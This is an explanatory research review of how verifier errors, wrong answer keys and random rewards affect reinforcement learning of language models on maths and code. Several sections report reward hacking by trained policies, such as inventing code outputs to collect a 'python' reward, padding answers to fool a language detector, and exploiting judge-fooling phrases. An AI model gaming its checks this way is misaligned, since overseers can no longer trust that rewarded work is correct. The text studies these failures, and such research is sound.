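The method that starts ahead therefore eventually displaces the others, much as Sinha and colleagues found for equally rewarded answers. Random errors slow this process but don't change which method prevails. The accuracy figures can't confirm the prediction, because a program counts as correct whatever method it uses.

The opposite happens among wrong methods, where the common ones become less common relative to the rare ones, so the remaining errors become more varied. This slows learning, because its speed is proportional to the sum of squared shares among the right methods plus the same sum among the wrong ones. The total is 2 with one right and one wrong method but 1.1 with one right method and ten equally common wrong ones, so training removes errors at little more than half the speed in the second case.

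Even accurate rewards cannot raise the probability of a right answer that the policy never produces. A language model gives almost any text some tiny probability, but that is little help in practice. In this experiment, the policy wrote 16 programs per problem over the whole of training. If each program had a one in a thousand chance of being right, the chance that at least one of the 16 was right was only 1.6%.

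Verifier errors make a problem harmful to training when every sampled program is wrong. With a perfect verifier, a group of eight wrong programs has no effect. If the verifier rewards 20% of wrong programs, there is an 83% chance that at least one of the eight earns a reward, and the update then favours a wrong program.

Rad and colleagues conclude that this kind of training reweights what the model can already do and cannot reliably add anything new. This conclusion may be too strong for a whole training run, because their formula treats each problem separately. Practice on easier problems changes the parameters the model also uses for harder ones, which could make it more likely to solve them.

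### Reversing 40% of the rewards

A better-known result suggests that noise hardly matters. In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B, a larger model from the same family, on maths problems and reversed 40% of the rewards. Accuracy rose from 5% to 72%, compared with 75% for error-free rewards. If the errors affected right and wrong answers equally, J was 0.2, but the model still gained 67 points, compared with 70 for error-free rewards. The programming model, with a J of 0.3, made less than half of its possible gain.

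Both results are compatible with the formula, under which a policy can catch up with enough training. But another experiment by Lv and colleagues suggests a different explanation. When they rewarded the model for using phrases typical of careful reasoning, such as "First, I need to", without checking its answers, accuracy still reached more than 70%.

Most of the rise from 5% therefore didn't depend on information about which answers were right. Error-free checking added less than five points over the phrase reward, and checking with 40% errors added less than two, so the experiment had little room to show how much the errors reduced the model's performance. Lv and colleagues take their results as a sign that much depends on the abilities a model acquires in pretraining, its earlier training on large amounts of text.

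The programming experiment is more informative about noise. Rewards unrelated to correctness gave a gain of only 0.6 points there, so the improvement at higher values of J must have come mainly from the test results.

### Checkers that repeat their mistakes

*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* objects that Lv and colleagues' random errors are a poor match for real training, where a fixed set of rules usually checks the answers and gives the same answer the same verdict every time. The objection applies equally to the programming experiment, which also drew a new random error for each program.

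If a verifier errs at random on 40% of its checks, any correct program earns 0.6 on average and any incorrect one earns 0.4. If the verifier is deterministic, some correct programs always earn 0 and some incorrect ones always earn 1, so repetition doesn't cancel these errors.

J can start at 0.2 in both cases, but with the deterministic verifier it falls if the policy shifts towards the incorrect programs that earn rewards. Rad and colleagues note that their formula can handle error rates that change during training, but they tested only fixed rates.

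Real test suites repeat their mistakes. The Fibonacci tests, for example, always accept a function that only stores the three tested values. Rad and colleagues warn that tests become sparser on harder problems and that models increasingly write the tests. In the extreme, they say, passing could have almost nothing to do with correctness. Their own tests were also imperfect, so the run with J = 1 probably contained some false positives.

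*Noisy Data is Destructive* cites, as an example of errors in real data, insufficient test coverage in SWE-bench, a benchmark in which models try to fix problems in existing software. These faults show how hard it is to write adequate tests. But SWE-bench is meant for evaluating models, not training them, so its faults cannot be used to estimate how many rewards are wrong in a typical training run.

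### Correcting rewards with known error rates

Cai and colleagues propose two ways of compensating for random errors when the trainer knows how common they are. The *backward correction* is the rescaling that made up for 40% errors in the sum. With r for the reward from the verifier, a for the false-positive rate and b for the false-negative rate, it is

corrected reward = (r − a) / (1 − a − b)

Suppose the verifier accepts 10% of wrong programs and rejects 20% of right ones, so J is 1 − 0.1 − 0.2 = 0.7. An accepted program then gets a reward of 0.9/0.7 = 1.29, and a rejected one gets −0.1/0.7 = −0.14. The average reward is 1 for right programs and 0 for wrong ones, as with a perfect verifier.

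The *forward correction* uses only the false-negative rate:

weight = r − (1 − b)

In the example, an accepted program gets a weight of +0.2 and a rejected one gets −0.8. Correct programs average 0 and incorrect ones average −0.7. The difference is J, or 0.7, compared with 1 for a perfect verifier, so the average update points in the same direction but is smaller. The backward correction divides by J, which makes it unstable when J is small. This version avoids that division.

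Neither correction adds information about which programs are right. Without correction, right programs receive an average reward of 0.8 and wrong ones 0.1, a difference of 0.7. Subtracting the same number from every reward doesn't change the average update, as Cai and colleagues acknowledge, and dividing by J only makes it larger. In theory, the uncorrected rewards therefore already push the policy in the right direction. Corrections can still matter in practice because of the KL penalty, clipping and the small number of rollouts in each update.

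Cai and colleagues nevertheless report clear improvements. They trained four models on maths problems, using rewards with the error rates from the example, and tested them on six sets of problems. For most of the models, both corrections brought average accuracy close to the level reached with error-free rewards.

They also tried the forward correction on the natural errors of a rule-based maths checker. To estimate how often the checker rejected right answers, they had a small language model re-examine a random sample of the rejected ones. For example, if the checker accepts 100 answers and rejects 300, the language model might re-examine 30 of the rejected ones and find four correct. That suggests about 40 correct answers among the 300, and a false-negative rate of 40 out of 140, or 29%. The following table gives the average accuracy over the six sets.

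| Source of the rewards | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 20.3% | 45.2% | 12.6% | 25.2% |
| Rule-based checker | 31.6% | 50.8% | 15.9% | 41.1% |
| Language model as judge | 27.0% | 49.6% | 8.7% | 29.6% |
| Checker, with rejected answers sent to the language model | 30.1% | 51.2% | 14.1% | 39.3% |
| Checker, with forward correction | 33.7% | 53.2% | 17.3% | 43.1% |

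The forward correction improved on the plain checker's result by 1.4 to 2.4 points. For three of the four models, letting the language model overturn individual rejections gave worse results than letting the rejections stand. A likely reason is that the language model also accepts some wrong answers, which matters more when its verdicts are used as rewards than when they only help estimate a rate.

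Some of these gains may come from dropping GRPO's normalization rather than from the correction itself. Cai and colleagues leave the normalization out of the corrected runs because it would cancel either correction, so those runs differ from ordinary GRPO in two ways.

The trainer also has to know the error rates, at least roughly. Suppose the true rates are 10% and 20% but the trainer assumes 20% and 30%. The backward correction then divides by 0.5 instead of 0.7, and the average reward gap between right and wrong answers becomes 1.4 instead of 1. In Cai and colleagues' tests, the backward correction worked well when the estimated rates were too low, but got worse as the estimates rose above the true rates. Errors of up to ten percentage points in the estimated false-negative rate barely affected the forward correction.

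Error rates can also change while the policy learns. Cai and colleagues cite findings that some language-model judges, including GPT-4o, accept 35% to 67% of wrong answers that open with a phrase such as "Let's solve this problem step by step". If the policy learned to use such a phrase, an earlier estimate of the false-positive rate would be useless.

One of their experiments partly answers the objection about deterministic checkers. The verifier rejected 5% of right answers in a standard format and 45% of those in a risky format, such as a decimal. It also accepted 20% of wrong answers. A fixed calculation on the text of the problem and the response determined each error, so the same response to the same problem always got the same verdict. Without correction, training reduced average accuracy from 20.3% to 17.6%. Accuracy rose to 31.2% with the backward correction and to 31.9% with the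 forward correction.

The drop without correction counts against the claim that noise affects only the speed of learning. J was positive for both formats, at 0.75 and 0.35, so the formula predicts slow improvement. Cai and colleagues don't explain why the model got worse. Long responses rarely repeat word for word, so two responses with the same wrong answer could still get different verdicts. The errors therefore did not consistently favour any one answer, which makes the test milder than it looks.

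*Noisy Data is Destructive* tested the forward correction on maths problems with half the answer keys wrong and found that it did no better than ordinary GRPO. A correction applied before the normalization would give the same result, so the comparison depends on how the trainer implements the correction. A more basic obstacle is that a wrong answer key or a faulty test affects one particular problem. If the tests for a problem always accept a certain wrong program and always reject the right one, the backward correction from the example gives the wrong program a reward of 1.29 and the right one −0.14 every time.

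## Arithmetic training with a checker that errs by rule

In the programming experiment, the verifier misjudged programs at random, so the policy could not learn to cause an error. Egashira and colleagues at ETH Zurich studied errors that a policy can learn to cause or avoid. They added a chosen error to a verifier that otherwise made no mistakes, then used it to train models to add and subtract decimal numbers.

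A typical problem is 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, which equals 79.637. The policy is prompted to reason step by step and put its answer in a box, and the verifier compares the boxed number with the correct result. A program generated the problems, so the policy got new ones at every step. The two main models were Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B. Training used DAPO's variant of GRPO and took 500 steps, each with 64 problems and four rollouts per problem. Egashira and colleagues set the difficulty so that both models began at about 20% accuracy and reached about 90% when trained with an error-free verifier.

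### Delay, plateau and collapse

After training, each model answered 500 new problems 16 times. The table gives the share of right answers.

| Error built into the verifier | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| No error | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Rewards 20% of wrong answers at random | 84.0% | 89.7% |
| Rewards 50% of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects 20% of right answers at random | 85.3% | 89.2% |
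| Rejects 50% of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers that use a certain format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Rejects right answers that do not use it | 85.1% | 84.6% |
| Rewards answers less than 10% off | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Rewards answers less than 100% off | 66.9% | 50.8% |
| Rewards any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Rewards any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

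Rewarding half of all wrong answers at random lowered Qwen's final score by 3.4 points and OLMo's by 6.1. Rewarding every answer that contained the word "python" lowered them by 85 and 91.5 points, leaving both models far below their scores before training.

Egashira and colleagues distinguish three kinds of harm. In a delay, accuracy lags behind the error-free run but eventually reaches a similar level. In a plateau, it rises but levels off at a lower level. In a collapse, it falls. They classify the effect of random errors as a delay, but this is doubtful for OLMo, which finished 13.5 points below its error-free run when the verifier rejected half of its right answers. Because the learning rate fell during training, the run can't show whether more steps at the original rate would have closed the gap.

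Rejecting half of the right answers and rewarding half of the wrong ones both give a J of 0.5. According to the formula for the sum, once most answers are right, rejecting right answers slows learning more than rewarding wrong ones. OLMo's results fit this (80.0% with right answers rejected, 87.4% with wrong ones rewarded), but Qwen did slightly better with right answers rejected.

### Rejections that the policy can avoid

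The format in the table is the LaTeX code that opens a displayed formula. Both models often wrote this code when they trained with an error-free verifier. When the verifier rejected right answers containing the code, the policy stopped using it and then received accurate rewards. Both models finished within half a point of the error-free run. OLMo did better with this rule than when the verifier rejected 20% of right answers at random, because a policy can learn to avoid errors that follow a rule but not random ones. The opposite rule, which rejected right answers without the code, also did Qwen little harm but lowered OLMo's score by almost nine points. Egashira and colleagues do not explain this difference.

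A more extreme rule made the verifier reject every right answer in English. At first, this meant nearly all right answers, so J was close to zero. If the error rate had stayed that high, the models would have learned almost nothing. But Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to fill its answers with repeated English words, which caused the language detector to misclassify them. Rejections soon became rare, and accuracy rose, although later than with the format rule.

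Calling this a delay assumes that only the numerical answer matters. Someone who wanted an explanation in English would consider both models spoiled. The policy also needs some way to avoid the error. Egashira and colleagues note that if a verifier rejects every answer in some subject, training on that subject cannot teach the policy anything.

### Rewards for near misses

A verifier that tolerates errors below 10% accepts any answer between about 71.7 and 87.6 when the correct result is 79.637. With a tolerance of 100%, it accepts any answer between 0 and about 159. In both cases, accuracy rose and then stopped improving. By about step 50, almost every wrong answer was close enough to earn a reward. Most groups then had four equal rewards, so their advantages were zero and the policy could no longer learn from them.

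This agrees with the formula if J can change during training. As the false-positive rate approaches 1, J approaches zero and learning stops. Some of the earlier progress may not have required much learning. Sampling words less randomly raises the untrained Qwen model's score from 20.6% to 53.3%, which is most of the way to the 69.2% it reached when trained with a 10% tolerance.

Egashira and colleagues then halved the range of accepted answers, keeping only the part above or only the part below the correct result. The one-sided verifier makes fewer errors at the start because it accepts only some of the wrong answers the two-sided one accepts. The outcome was still worse, especially for OLMo. They suggest that a one-sided range pushes the policy towards guessing too high or too low.

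A verifier that errs in only one direction can plausibly train a policy to aim for the wrong number. Suppose the correct result is 100 and the tolerance is 10%. If the verifier accepts 90 to 110, a policy that is sometimes slightly off does best by aiming for 100. If it accepts only 100 to 110, the safest target is 105, even though an exact answer still earns the full reward. This bias cannot be detected from the error rate at the start.

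Real verifiers have tolerances too, though much smaller ones. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, found that the maths checker accepts off-by-one answers from 10,000 upwards because it allows a relative error of 0.0001. For a result of 79.637, this tolerance accepts only answers within about 0.008. Xin did not train a model with this checker, but Egashira and colleagues tried the same tolerance on a third model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, and its accuracy still levelled off early. With larger tolerances, the model got worse, perhaps because it could already produce nearly correct answers and exact ones earned no more reward.

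### Why "Certainly" and "python" had different effects

Both word rules reward an answer regardless of the number in the box. Under the "Certainly" rule, the model put the word at the start and then mostly worked through the problem as before. Under the "python" rule, it wrote a short program, which it could not run during training, and invented an output. In one example, the program was a reasonable way to calculate 79.637, but the model gave its output as −33.054.

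Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with the *conditional advantage* of a feature. They first compute the advantage that an error-free verifier would have given each rollout. The conditional advantage is the average of these values over the rollouts that contain the feature:

C = average true advantage of the rollouts with the feature

Suppose one of four answers is right. Its true advantage is +1.73, and that of each wrong answer is −0.58. A phrase that appears in the right answer and in one wrong answer has a conditional advantage of (1.73 − 0.58) / 2 = +0.58. If it appears only in two wrong answers, the value is −0.58. A positive value means outputs with the phrase tend to be better than the others.

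To test the idea, the researchers sampled 10,240 outputs from the untrained OLMo model and picked three-token phrases that appeared in 5% to 15% of them. They used all 30 suitable phrases with a positive conditional advantage and about a quarter of the 119 with a negative one. For each phrase, they trained a separate model with a verifier that rewarded any output containing it. Four of the results show the pattern.

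| Rewarded phrase | Conditional advantage | Outputs containing it at the start | Accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | +0.27 | 12.1% | 68% |
| "add the first" | +0.21 | 5.1% | 72% |
| "let me verify" | −0.14 | 5.9% | 89% |
| "reason step by" | −0.13 | 12.8% | 2% |

Phrases that tended to appear in right answers led to a plateau, even if they were fairly rare at first, because the policy learned them along with correct working. Phrases that tended to appear in wrong answers caused a collapse if they were common and had little effect if they were rare. The last two phrases in the table have almost the same conditional advantage, but the policy dropped "let me verify" and learned to produce "reason step by" by repeatedly copying the prompt instead of answering.

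These results cover a narrow range of frequencies, and even "rare" here means about one output in twenty. Some runs also reached a time limit and stopped early because the collapsing models wrote very long outputs.

The collapse contradicts the formula for the sum, which predicts a fall in accuracy only when J is negative. J could not be negative here, because the verifier with the "python" rule never rejected a right answer. The formula treats all wrong answers alike and each answer as a single choice, but a policy chooses a way of working before it arrives at a number. At the start, ordinary working led to a reward about 20% of the time, while an answer containing "python" was always rewarded. Training therefore favoured writing code, and accuracy fell because the model was bad at arithmetic when it wrote code.

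### When the wrong reward comes only some of the time

The experiment most directly relevant to the common claim made the "python" error less consistent. The verifier rewarded 80% or 50% of wrong answers containing the word, instead of all of them.

At 80%, training was much slower than with an error-free verifier, but accuracy no longer collapsed permanently. Qwen's accuracy fell at first, began to recover after about step 100 and was still below the error-free level at the end. At 50%, the policy did not exploit the error, and training went nearly as well as without it. The near-miss and "Certainly" rules also did less harm when they applied only some of the time.

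Gupta and Joshi attribute the result at 50% to a conditional advantage that was too low. This can't be the reason under the definition above, because conditional advantage depends on the true rewards, which don't change with the error rate. The average rewards for code and ordinary working explain the result better. If the error always occurs, code is rewarded every time, and ordinary working can never do better. If it occurs half the time, code gets an average reward of about 0.5. Ordinary working starts at about 0.2 but can reach 0.86 for Qwen, so it eventually gets a higher average reward. At 80%, code gets about 0.8, which ordinary working exceeds only when the policy is nearly as good as it can get. This would explain why Qwen first got worse and then recovered.

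The common claim is therefore wrong for this kind of error. A policy learns quickly from a reward that is consistently wrong, but it learns the error. Making that reward unreliable gives the policy an incentive to return to solving the problem.

The experiment doesn't completely isolate consistency, because a verifier that makes the error half as often also gives fewer wrong rewards. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) kept the number of errors constant. They trained a very small model, with about 100,000 parameters, on 64 single-digit multiplications. For each problem, the verifier accepted the right answer and exactly one wrong one. In one version, each problem had its own wrong answer, and in another, all 64 shared the same one, as if the verifier always accepted 99.

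Accuracy reached 97.4% when the checker accepted a different wrong answer for each problem, but only 84.0% when it accepted the same one for all of them. Because the same parameters serve all the problems, accepting or rejecting an answer such as 99 on one problem makes it more or less likely on the others too. If the checker accepts a wrong answer on only one problem, training on the other 63 therefore makes that answer less likely. When Li and colleagues gave the policy separate parameters for each problem, sharing the wrong answer made almost no difference.

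The size of the effect is uncertain. With a shared wrong answer, the fraction of rewarded answers that were wrong ranged from 2% to 56% over ten runs, and in half of them it ended below its starting value of about 13%. With a learning rate three times as high, it rose in all ten. Li and colleagues also found that two ways of repairing the verifier could lead to accuracies up to 38 percentage points apart, even though both removed the same number of errors. They recommend first fixing the mistakes that a model repeats across problems.

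### Differences between models

The main pattern held across both models, three random seeds and two other variants of GRPO. It also held for OLMo3-32B, a larger model that Egashira and colleagues trained for half as many steps. But the same error could be harmless for one model and serious for another.

Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which was already trained to follow instructions, never wrote the word "python", so the error never occurred and the model learned as if the verifier were perfect. But rewarding "Certainly" stopped its progress at a much lower level than for the two base models. Egashira and colleagues suspect that the word mattered less for this model's accuracy, since the model could give many right answers without the word.

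Combining two errors also affected the models differently. When the verifier rewarded answers with "Certainly" but rejected everything in English, Qwen switched to Chinese and seldom wrote the word. The rejection rule therefore protected Qwen from the other error, and Qwen suffered only a delay. OLMo stayed with English and collapsed, and the rejection rule made its outcome worse.

Some features are also hard for a policy to learn to produce. Egashira and colleagues rewarded any answer whose length fell within a certain range. For most ranges, the policy rarely exploited this, and the reward only delayed training. The exception was a range around 300 tokens, close to the length the model would have reached anyway. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a similar case, in which a policy was slow to exploit a rewarded format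 that it could produce in only 66% of attempts.

### Consistent errors in real verifiers

Egashira and colleagues designed their errors by hand, so the results show what can happen but not how often. The risk depends partly on the type of verifier. Cai and colleagues counted the errors of two verifiers on 500 maths problems. A rule-based checker wrongly rejected 52 answers and wrongly accepted none, while a language model acting as judge wrongly rejected 81 and wrongly accepted 168. In the arithmetic experiment, wrong rejections mostly delayed learning, while wrong acceptances could cause a plateau or collapse.

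Training with such judges can collapse. Gupta and Joshi describe a run in which 94% of a policy's outputs became the words "Thought Process:", because the judge tended to accept answers that began this way. But not every wrongly accepted answer spreads. The faulty programs in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* did not become more common, and Gupta and Joshi report that accuracy on other problems hardly changed.

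Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tried to predict which of a judge's errors a policy would exploit. They first trained the policy to produce 14 patterns that can fool judges, such as a single bracket. They then multiplied how often the policy produced each pattern by how often the judge accepted it. In 12 main runs, the policy learned to exploit at least one pattern, and the first one it exploited always had the highest product. The judge's acceptance rate alone predicted the first pattern in only six of the runs.

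In six runs, a second error pattern spread later, and each time the judge accepted it more often than the first. The policy thus seems to find the error that is more common at the start first, but the one rewarded more consistently can replace it later.

This evidence still doesn't establish that accepting wrong answers is always worse than rejecting correct ones. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) compares two language models as verifiers for programming. The smaller model rejected few correct programs but accepted more wrong ones than the larger model did, and its rewards were less useful. Each verifier was used in only one training run, so we can't separate the effects of the two kinds of error.

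### Occasional use of an error-free verifier

Egashira and colleagues tested whether occasional accurate rewards could counteract the verifier's errors. They used an error-free verifier at every tenth step and the faulty one at all the others. This mostly worked for errors that had caused a plateau, and accuracy kept rising towards that of the error-free run.

For "python", using the error-free verifier at every tenth step only slightly slowed the collapse in accuracy. Using it at every second step prevented the collapse, but a trainer who can check half of all steps properly has less reason to use the faulty verifier at all.

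In most cases, the policy kept the rewarded feature and learned to combine it with a correct answer, which both verifiers rewarded. The faulty verifier then rewarded every output, so from that point the policy learned only from the steps that used the error-free verifier. This explains why it still learned more slowly than with accurate rewards throughout.

### Why another study found severe harm from rejected answers

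In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) studied a large collection of maths problems and a widely used rule-based checker, and concluded that the checker's false negatives, its rejections of right answers, severely impair training. In the arithmetic experiment, by contrast, Qwen lost only 1.5 points when the verifier rejected half of its right answers.

Part of the disagreement comes from a misleading figure in the abstract of *TinyV*, which says that false negatives affect over 38% of model responses. The paper shows that this is a percentage of the responses the checker rejected. Xu and colleagues had a model answer each of more than 250,000 problems four times. They examined 226,000 rejected responses, of which two language models judged 87,000 correct. That is 38.5% of the rejected responses examined, but less than 9% of the total of about a million responses.

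The errors were more common during training, affecting about 20% of rollouts, because Xu and colleagues deliberately chose 5,000 difficult problems that tended to cause them. Early in training, the checker marked all eight rollouts wrong for 50% of the problems, while the language models did so for only 35%. The policy therefore learned nothing from about 15% of the problems, even though it had solved each of them at least once.

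Xu and colleagues then trained a small language model, TinyV, to recheck every answer the checker rejected. The next table compares policies trained with and without TinyV.

| Model and rewards | Average of four tests | Test of hard-to-check answers | Average of the other three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, checker only | 51.8% | 58.6% | 49.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, checker and TinyV | 54.5% | 68.7% | 49.7% |
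| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, checker only | 57.2% | 62.7% | 55.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, checker and TinyV | 60.0% | 69.1% | 56.9% |

The largest gain, 10 points, was on a test that Xu and colleagues built from problems the checker misjudges. On the other three tests, TinyV improved the average by only 0.2 and 1.6 points. These figures may understate the gains, because the same rule-based checker graded those tests and may have rejected some right answers again. Overall, though, the damage from false negatives seems to be mostly a delay with a modest final loss, which is milder than the word "severe" suggests. Xu and colleagues' mathematical argument is also about speed. They conclude that false negatives make the policy change less with each update, but not that they limit what it can finally learn.

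In the arithmetic experiment, the checker's error depended on something the policy could change, such as its format or language, whereas in Xu and colleagues' data it often depends on how someone happened to write the answer key. One key reads "Any odd number of participants", and the checker rejects "odd". Another gives 6.46 days for a problem whose exact answer is 84/13, and the checker rejects the fraction. The rule is consistent for each problem, but the policy never sees the key and can't infer from the prompt which wording or rounding will earn a reward, so a habit that works for one problem may fail for the next. On such problems, the policy is in much the same position as one whose verifier rejects every answer in a subject.

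Gupta and Joshi point out that Xu and colleagues don't report how often TinyV accepts wrong answers. The experiment in *TinyV* therefore compares one imperfect verifier with another, and can't measure the full harm from false negatives.

They also tried avoiding problems that are hard to check. Models trained on 5,000 problems with simple answers, using the same rule-based checker, averaged 49.2% and 56.6% on the four tests. Models trained on the hard-to-check problems did slightly better, at 51.8% and 57.2%, even though the checker wrongly rejected some of their correct answers. The two sets of problems also differ in other ways, including their source, but in this case more consistent rewards did not make up for a narrower choice of problems.

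## Maths training with wrong answer keys and random rewards

A wrong answer key rewards the same wrong answer every time the problem comes up. In real training, this is the closest thing to rewarding 1+1=3. Researchers disagree about how much harm it does. Some report that maths models improve almost as much with wrong keys, or with random rewards, as with right keys. Others object that many of the keys labelled wrong were actually right.

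### Five rewards for one model

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model with extra pretraining on maths, using five rewards. They used GRPO with 16 rollouts per problem and no KL penalty. The table gives the change in accuracy on MATH-500, a standard test of 500 problems, after 300 training steps. The model started at 49.4%.

| Reward | What earned a 1 | Change in points |
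|---|---|---|
| Correct | An answer that matched the right key | +29.1 |
| Majority | An answer that matched the model's most common answer before training | +27.1 |
| Incorrect | An answer that matched a wrong key | +24.1 |
| Random | Any answer, with a probability of 50% | +21.4 |
| Format | Any answer in a box | +13.8 |

Shao and colleagues made the wrong answer keys from the model's own mistakes. They took its most common answer to each problem and kept only the problems on which that answer was wrong. Training on these keys rewarded the model for repeating that wrong answer and gave no reward for the right one.

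Accuracy rose by more than 20 points with both the wrong answer key and random rewards, which the formula for the sum does not predict. J is negative with a wrong key, so accuracy should have fallen, and zero with random rewards, so accuracy should have drifted in no consistent direction.

The gains were smaller on newer problems. On the 2024 edition of AIME, an American school competition, correct keys added 15.3 points, and the format, random and incorrect rewards each added about 10. On the 2025 edition, which appeared after the model's training data ended, correct keys had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

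Most of the gains also disappeared with other model families. Two versions of OLMo2-7B improved substantially only with correct answer keys. Llama models gained little from the incorrect, random and format rewards, and some got worse. But general-purpose Qwen2.5 models improved even with wrong keys.

### Habits from pretraining

Shao and colleagues trace much of this difference to a habit that Qwen2.5-Math-7B already had. In 65% of its answers to MATH-500, it wrote Python code as part of its working, although it could not run the code and had to predict the output. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, and answers without it 28.0%. (One table in the paper gives 35.0% for answers without code, but only 28.0% fits the overall accuracy of 49.4%.)

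All five rewards made code more common at first. Its share rose to about 90% within 15 steps in most runs, and more slowly to 95.6% with random rewards. With correct keys, the share later fell as the model got better at solving problems in words.

Shao and colleagues then tested whether the code caused the gains. Without any training, they forced every answer to begin with "Let's solve this using Python". Accuracy rose from 49.4% to 64.4%, about 70% of the gain from training with random rewards.

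Rewarding any answer that contained the word "python" also raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B. In the arithmetic experiment by Egashira and colleagues, the same rule reduced accuracy to almost zero. Their idea of conditional advantage explains the difference, because answers with code tended to be better than answers without it in Qwen2.5-Math-7B and worse in the arithmetic models.

The other model families had no helpful coding habit that training could strengthen. Llama3.1-8B-Instruct never wrote code for these problems, and forcing it to start with the Python sentence cut its accuracy from 36.8% to 15.2%. A fine-tuned version of OLMo2-7B wrote code in 98% of its answers, but only 21% of those were right, compared with 40% of the answers it worked out in words.

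Greater use of code can't fully explain the gain, though. If the share of answers using code rose from 65% to 95%, and accuracy stayed the same for answers with and without code, overall accuracy would rise by about 10 points to 59.3%. Random rewards raised it by more than twice as much. Shao and colleagues also trained with wrong answer keys but gave no reward to answers containing "python". The gain on MATH-500 was as large as before, but the gain on harder tests was smaller. With the format reward, the same restriction removed the gain.

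They suggest that training also strengthened other useful habits, such as not repeating the same text. This would fit the result of Lv and colleagues, whose model improved when they rewarded only phrases typical of careful reasoning. Shao and colleagues offer two more possible explanations for the effect of wrong keys in particular. Many wrong keys are close to the right answer, so they reward working that is mostly sound. The policy also has to finish its working and state a result to match any key, so a wrong key acts partly as a format reward.

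### How a coin flip can change a policy

Random rewards contain no information about the answers, so it is harder to explain why they would strengthen any habit. Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to clipping, which GRPO uses to limit each update.

Their training program sampled 1,024 rollouts at a time and made eight updates from them. After the first update, the policy differed from the one that had generated the rollouts, so the program calculated the ratio of each token's new probability to its old one. Clipping removed any further push upwards if the ratio rose above 1.2, and any further push downwards if it fell below 0.8.

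With random rewards, the upward and downward pushes on a token's probability are equally strong on average, so they cancel while the ratio of its new probability to its old one is between 0.8 and 1.2. Clipping removes the upward pushes above 1.2 and the downward pushes below 0.8, so the remaining pushes move the probability back towards its old value.

Clipping limits how much more probable rare tokens can become, but not common ones. A token with an old probability of 0.02 meets the downward pull once it passes its upper limit of 0.024. A token with an old probability of 0.85 never meets it, because its upper limit is 1.02 and a probability can't exceed 1. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the common tokens included the start of a Python solution.

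When Shao and colleagues turned clipping off, or made only one update per batch so that clipping never applied, random rewards did not reliably improve the model in 650 steps. This evidence is imperfect because the runs with one update per batch had only an eighth as many updates, and some runs without clipping reached high accuracy by chance, as one would expect at J = 0.

*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) similarly describes training with clipping and random rewards as mainly changing the policy's entropy, a measure of how varied its choices are, without using information from the rewards. Lower entropy helps only if the outputs that remain are good.

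In June 2025, Shao and colleagues still described the mechanism as an open question. In their February 2026 revision, they proposed clipping as the explanation and stated that such gains on Qwen models can arise without any real improvement in ability. In the conference version, they recommended training with meaningless rewards as a control, because if random rewards produce most of a method's improvement, that improvement can't be attributed to the method's own reward.

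### Leaked tests or familiar tasks

Another explanation is that Qwen's earlier training data included the test problems. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes the results with bad rewards to this contamination. On this view, training makes the model more likely to recall the answers rather than teaching it to solve the problems.

There is evidence that some problems leaked into training data. In *Mirage or Method?*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 question and asked them to continue. Qwen2.5-7B reproduced the rest word for word for 21.2% of the questions, and Llama-3.1-8B for 3.8%. The weak results of bad rewards on AIME 2025 also suggest leakage.

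*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) identifies layers of the network that appear to switch the model from reasoning to recall. But it counts a question as leaked if the model answers it wrongly before training and correctly afterwards. A question that the model had learned to solve by reasoning would also meet this test.

Wu and colleagues argue that leaks are not necessary and that what matters is how well the model's existing abilities fit the task. They measure this with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k answers is right. With n sampled answers, c of them right, the estimate for one problem is

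pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers out of n. If a model gives 16 answers to a problem and four are right, its pass@4 is 1 − 495/1820, or 73%. The model is right only a quarter of the time, but it can solve the problem. In Wu and colleagues' terms, a high pass@k means a good fit.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on maths and on logic puzzles. The next table gives the models' accuracy on three of the tests. SynLogic is a set of synthetic puzzles, and Operation tests whether a model can apply newly defined mathematical operations.

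| Model and test | Before | Correct | Random | Incorrect | Format |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, MATH-500 | 40.8% | 71.0% | 57.5% | 57.0% | 55.3% |
| Qwen, Operation | 27.2% | 82.4% | 53.6% | 60.8% | 37.2% |
| Qwen, SynLogic | 1.5% | 42.6% | 10.2% | 0.0% | 1.5% |
| Llama, MATH-500 | 32.5% | 38.6% | 26.8% | 26.4% | 31.5% |
| Llama, Operation | 60.4% | 76.0% | 69.2% | 70.0% | 68.8% |
| Llama, SynLogic | 0.8% | 21.0% | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.8% |

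Both models had a high pass@k on Operation, and neither could complete any of its questions from memory. Random and incorrect rewards still raised their accuracy, which is good evidence that leaked test questions are not the only cause of such gains. It also shows that Qwen models are not the only ones that can improve with bad rewards. On SynLogic, where both models started near zero, bad rewards mostly failed to raise accuracy, while correct rewards added 20 to 41 points.

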